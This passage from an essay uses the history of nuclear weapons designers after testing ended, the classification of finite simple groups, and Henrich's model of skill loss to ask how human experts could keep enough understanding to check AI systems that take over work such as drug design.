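Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers and lost more than 400. McNamara (2006), an anthropologist who arrived at the laboratory in 1997 and spent six years there, describes what followed in *TRUTH is Generated HERE*. Some of the staff she met joked that they were relics and dinosaurs. One engineer, whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of tests, asked her how to save a dying culture. She also watched a retired scientist add notes to data from a 1980s test because only he knew what might have affected the readings,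 knowledge he said was "all in my head."

The laboratories archived drawings and reports and recorded veteran staff on video. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality*, one scientist's colleagues dreaded his retirement because his memory was so good that he had not written important things down. They began filming him and everyone else who was about to leave.

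McNamara doubts that archives can do much alone. A memo written before a test made sense to the people preparing the test, but someone who finds it thirty years later can read every word without knowing which problem it was meant to solve.

She was more impressed by the training. Senior designers at Los Alamos set up TITANS, a two-year classified programme in which newcomers wrote a thesis and defended it before senior colleagues. The lecturers mixed technical lessons with stories about embarrassing failures and designs that unexpectedly worked. A young designer who worked closely with two respected veterans told her, "I'm learning the lore."

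In Collins and Evans's terms, he and his contemporaries are contributory experts in looking after weapons but special interactional experts in explosive testing, since they have never run a test and know the work through people who did.

The new work was also demanding. Gusterson (2005), another anthropologist, writes that some scientific problems had become so small that even a change of glue in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team. Others had grown, such as how to interpret test data from the 1950s using modern physics. Through a programme called Stockpile Stewardship, the government paid for powerful computers and for experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Looking back in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Gusterson says the programme gave Livermore new ways to train apprentices and to establish whose judgement counted.

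By 2006 McNamara could describe the weapons programmes as "remarkably healthy". They were recruiting more people than she had expected, and nobody had openly challenged their credibility. More recently, *Maintaining the Real Nuclear Deterrent*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the laboratory directors have never used their annual assessments to ask for a return to testing or revealed a major problem with a weapon in them.

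So the community survived, which is evidence against premise 5. It is weaker evidence that the designers' judgement survived, because the people whose judgement is in question are the ones reporting that all is well. McNamara's paper also came from one of the laboratories, Sandia. Gusterson notes that Livermore took only a decade to go from insisting that tests were essential to saying that they were not. In 1995 a senior designer told him that an inexperienced designer with a simulation program is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced that their judgement is excellent.

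Outsiders disagree about how much this matters. Spring and Dodge (2013), in *Keeping Nuclear Testing on the Table*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, warned that everyone with experience of testing would retire within a few years. Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Searchlight New Mexico that there was "absolutely no scientific need" for new explosive tests, since every weapon in the stockpile has a design that passed full-scale tests when it was new. Both views could be right, because the old designs may be sound even if fewer people could now judge a new one.

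Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, proposed reducing the need for judgement by replacing ageing weapons with identical copies of designs that had worked. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said that batches of material are never quite the same and that no specification is complete. Somebody would still have to judge whether small differences between a copy and the original matter.

The most useful check on the designers may have been the disappointing early results from Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser meant to get more energy out of a fusion experiment than the laser put in. Its former director had predicted success by late 2012. According to a government report that year, the experiments were producing less energy than the simulations had predicted. The facility did not succeed until December 2022. The shortfall showed that designers who had never seen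 a weapons test still had work that could prove their programs wrong.

### A proof that four people understood

Mathematicians have had a similar worry about a single theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes the symmetries of something, such as the ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same as before. Mathematicians can break any finite group down into finite simple groups, roughly as they can break a whole number into primes. According to the theorem, mathematicians have found every finite simple group.

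Ronald Solomon, who spent his career on the proof, compared the result to the periodic table in an interview with Plus Magazine. He said nobody would be embarrassed if a chemist discovered another element, but another finite simple group would embarrass the mathematicians who claim to have proved there are no more.

According to the University of Warwick's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, more than 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, in over 500 articles totalling around 20,000 journal pages. Scientific American (2015) reported that Solomon and three colleagues, then aged between 66 and 71, might be the only people alive who understood it. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," said Stephen Smith, one of the four. Solomon did not know of anyone who had read the whole proof.

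Work on a second proof had begun long before that. Solomon recalls that in 1981, when the first proof seemed nearly finished, Daniel Gorenstein and Richard Lyons agreed to set out the whole argument, apart from some background results, in a series of volumes. Solomon soon joined them. Gorenstein died in 1992, but the work continued, and Inna Capdeboscq of Warwick is now one of the authors. Ten volumes have appeared, and the series should run to about 5,000 pages.

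Rewriting the proof is probably a better way to preserve expertise than filming people before they retire, because mathematicians have to work through the reasoning again and find out when they cannot make a step work. A newcomer like Capdeboscq can join by contributing to the mathematics, and she can ask the older authors about whatever puzzles her. Gorenstein and Lyons started while many of the original authors were still active, and drug designers who expected AI to displace them would do well to start as early.

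The volumes may still preserve the proof better than they preserve a community. Someone could spend years reading 5,000 pages and get little credit for it, which is one reason Thurston gave for the decline of foliations. Other mathematicians can use the theorem without understanding the proof, so they have no pressing need for successors to the four unless somebody finds a gap.

Neither these mathematicians nor the weapons designers had a faster rival: nobody was producing better proofs by methods the mathematicians could not follow, and no machine was designing better weapons. Both cases are therefore evidence about whether a small group can keep a language alive, but much weaker evidence about whether it can keep up with AI.

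### How many people a skill needs

In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of how small populations lose skills. Suppose N learners all copy the most skilled person among them. Because the skill is hard to learn, the most common result falls short of that person's level by α. β measures how widely the learners' results spread. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. On average, the best of N learners then beats the most common result by β(0.577 + ln N).

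That learner becomes the model for the next generation. The average learner trails the best one by the same distance each time, so the average and the best move together:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, one of whom may come close to the teacher or surpass them. Skill holds steady when the two cancel out, at a population of N*:

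0 = −α + β(0.577 + ln N*)

ln N* = α/β − 0.577

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill steady |
|---|---|
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |

With fewer learners than the threshold, each generation is on average less skilled than the last. Each time α/β rises by one, the threshold is multiplied by about 2.7. A skill that is hard to copy may therefore need a surprisingly large population.

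Nobody seems to have measured α or β for weapons design or group theory, so the model cannot show whether either group was too small. In the model, fifty learners can maintain a skill if α/β is below about 4.5, but four learners can maintain only a skill that is easier to pass on, with α/β below about 2.

The formula also suggests that teaching matters more than recruitment. Going from eighty designers to fifty reduces the gain by just under half of β per generation. If α/β is 6, a group of fifty learners loses about 1.5β per generation, and teaching that cut the copying loss by a quarter would almost stop the decline. Recruitment would have the same effect only if the group grew to more than 220.

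But the model relies on learners knowing whom to copy. In the weapons laboratories, nuclear tests used to help identify the best designers. A senior designer told McNamara that the important people had been "tested by nuclear test experience", and wondered who would certify their replacements. If learners cannot tell who is best and copy somebody at random, average skill changes by −α + 0.577β, which does not depend on N, so a thousand experts who could not find out which of them was right would lose skill as fast as ten.

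Learners in Henrich's model also have only living people to copy, and never improve once they have been taught. Experts with archives can study the work of people who died long ago, so the written part of their skill need not get worse with each generation. People who practise also keep learning from their mistakes. For such experts, the model is most relevant to the unwritten part of a skill, and to groups that no longer get results they could use to correct themselves.

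An AI teacher might reduce α, since it would be endlessly patient and never retire. But people who all learned from the same system would probably turn out more alike, which would also reduce β. If α/β started at 6, and the AI halved α but cut β to a third of its value, a group of fifty would lose skill about as fast as before, because the shortage of unusually good pupils would offset the better teaching.

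Treating a skill as a single number is also a simplification, because a group's average skill could hold steady while an essential specialism disappeared. McNamara says that no one person understood everything about running a nuclear test, which could involve hundreds of staff. At Los Alamos, one of the groups that had measured what happened during explosions lost most of its members to retirement between 1996 and 2000.

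### Doing the old work or directing the machines

If AI took over drug design, some chemists might go on designing drugs themselves, although the machines did it better. Others might direct the machines by setting their targets, choosing which molecules to make and checking the results. Companies would be more willing to pay for directing the machines, and this work would keep people in contact with the frontier practice. But the people who did it might not understand how to design a drug.

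Directing AI is a separate practice and would develop its own language. People who direct AI would talk about which instructions a system tends to misread, how its reports look when an experiment has gone wrong, and when to ask for a second run. Someone could speak this language fluently while knowing very little chemistry.

An editor who publishes Japanese novels in English but cannot read Japanese is in a similar position. She can discuss tone with her translators and notice when a character's age changes between chapters, but she cannot tell when a graceful English sentence mistranslates the original. A colleague who had studied Japanese for a few years would translate much worse than the people she employs, but could check a suspicious page against the original.

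Chemists who kept up the old work would be like that colleague. They could catch some of the machines' mistakes as long as the machines used methods they recognised. If the methods diverged completely, the chemists could no longer check the work, just as neither editor could judge novels in a language they couldn't read.

At first the directors would understand the old work too, because they would have been chemists. The risk comes with their successors, who would learn to direct AI from other directors and would use many of the same words. A director who had spent years in a laboratory might call a molecule "unstable" and think of samples that had gone brown in the bottle. Her successor might think only of a warning on a screen, and in most meetings nobody would notice the difference.

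The weapons laboratories have already been through a change like this. John Browne, a former director of Los Alamos, said that his staff had moved from designing, testing and producing weapons to "surveillance-evaluation-response". Those who joined after 1992 supervise weapons that came from a practice they never took part in. If they understand that practice, much of their understanding comes from talking with the people who did it.

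An imitation game could show how much the younger designers understand about nuclear testing. They would play against people who had run tests, with other veterans as judges. Secrecy would restrict the questions, but MacKenzie and Spinardi were able to discuss the design process in reasonable detail without touching on anything classified. If the younger designers passed, that would be good evidence that supervisors can learn to understand work they have never done, at least from the people who did it. The experiment would have to be done soon, because CSIS says that very few people who took part in testing are still at the laboratories.

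Much would also depend on what directors had to do. A director who approves whichever drug does best in a trial needs no chemistry, but one who has to explain why twelve molecules failed and predict what the thirteenth will do is doing part of a chemist's job. A company could require its directors to make such explanations and predictions, and to design a molecule by hand every year and see how it performed. This would slow them down a little but regularly show them where their understanding was wrong.

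### What it costs to keep a skill

Stockpile Stewardship is a very expensive example of deliberate upkeep. It aims to keep the weapons reliable without testing them, which includes training people to judge their reliability. According to the Institute for Advanced Study essay, it cost $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion a year by about 2015. That money also paid for lasers and supercomputers, so it is a poor guide to the cost of keeping a few dozen people competent. If fifty chemists cost $500,000 each a year, including their laboratories, keeping them would cost $25 million a year, which is usually far less than the cost of developing one successful drug.

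Giving the chemists a reason to care might be harder. McNamara mentions that some of the scientists Gusterson interviewed at Livermore found stewardship boring, and one compared it to "polishing turds". She found little of this boredom at Los Alamos, where most of the designers she met believed that their work helped to prevent war. Chemists would struggle to feel the same about designing drugs that no patient would ever take. They would have a better reason to maintain their skills if, for example, a company had to answer their objections before it could start a trial.

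Some people would prefer certain skills to disappear. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with breaking up the institutions and materials that support nuclear weapons. Practising these skills to maintain them can then look like a way around a ban. In 1998, engineers at Sandia planned a flight test that the laboratory described as an exercise to hone their skills. Critics accused the laboratory of evading restrictions set by Congress, and it cancelled the test.

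Chemists could go on making molecules and testing them on cells without objection, but finding out what a molecule does to people requires testing it in patients. No ethics committee would approve a trial of a drug that the chemists themselves expected to be worse than the machine's. After a generation, none of them would have seen a drug of their own succeed or fail in a patient, which is what the official most needs to ask them about.
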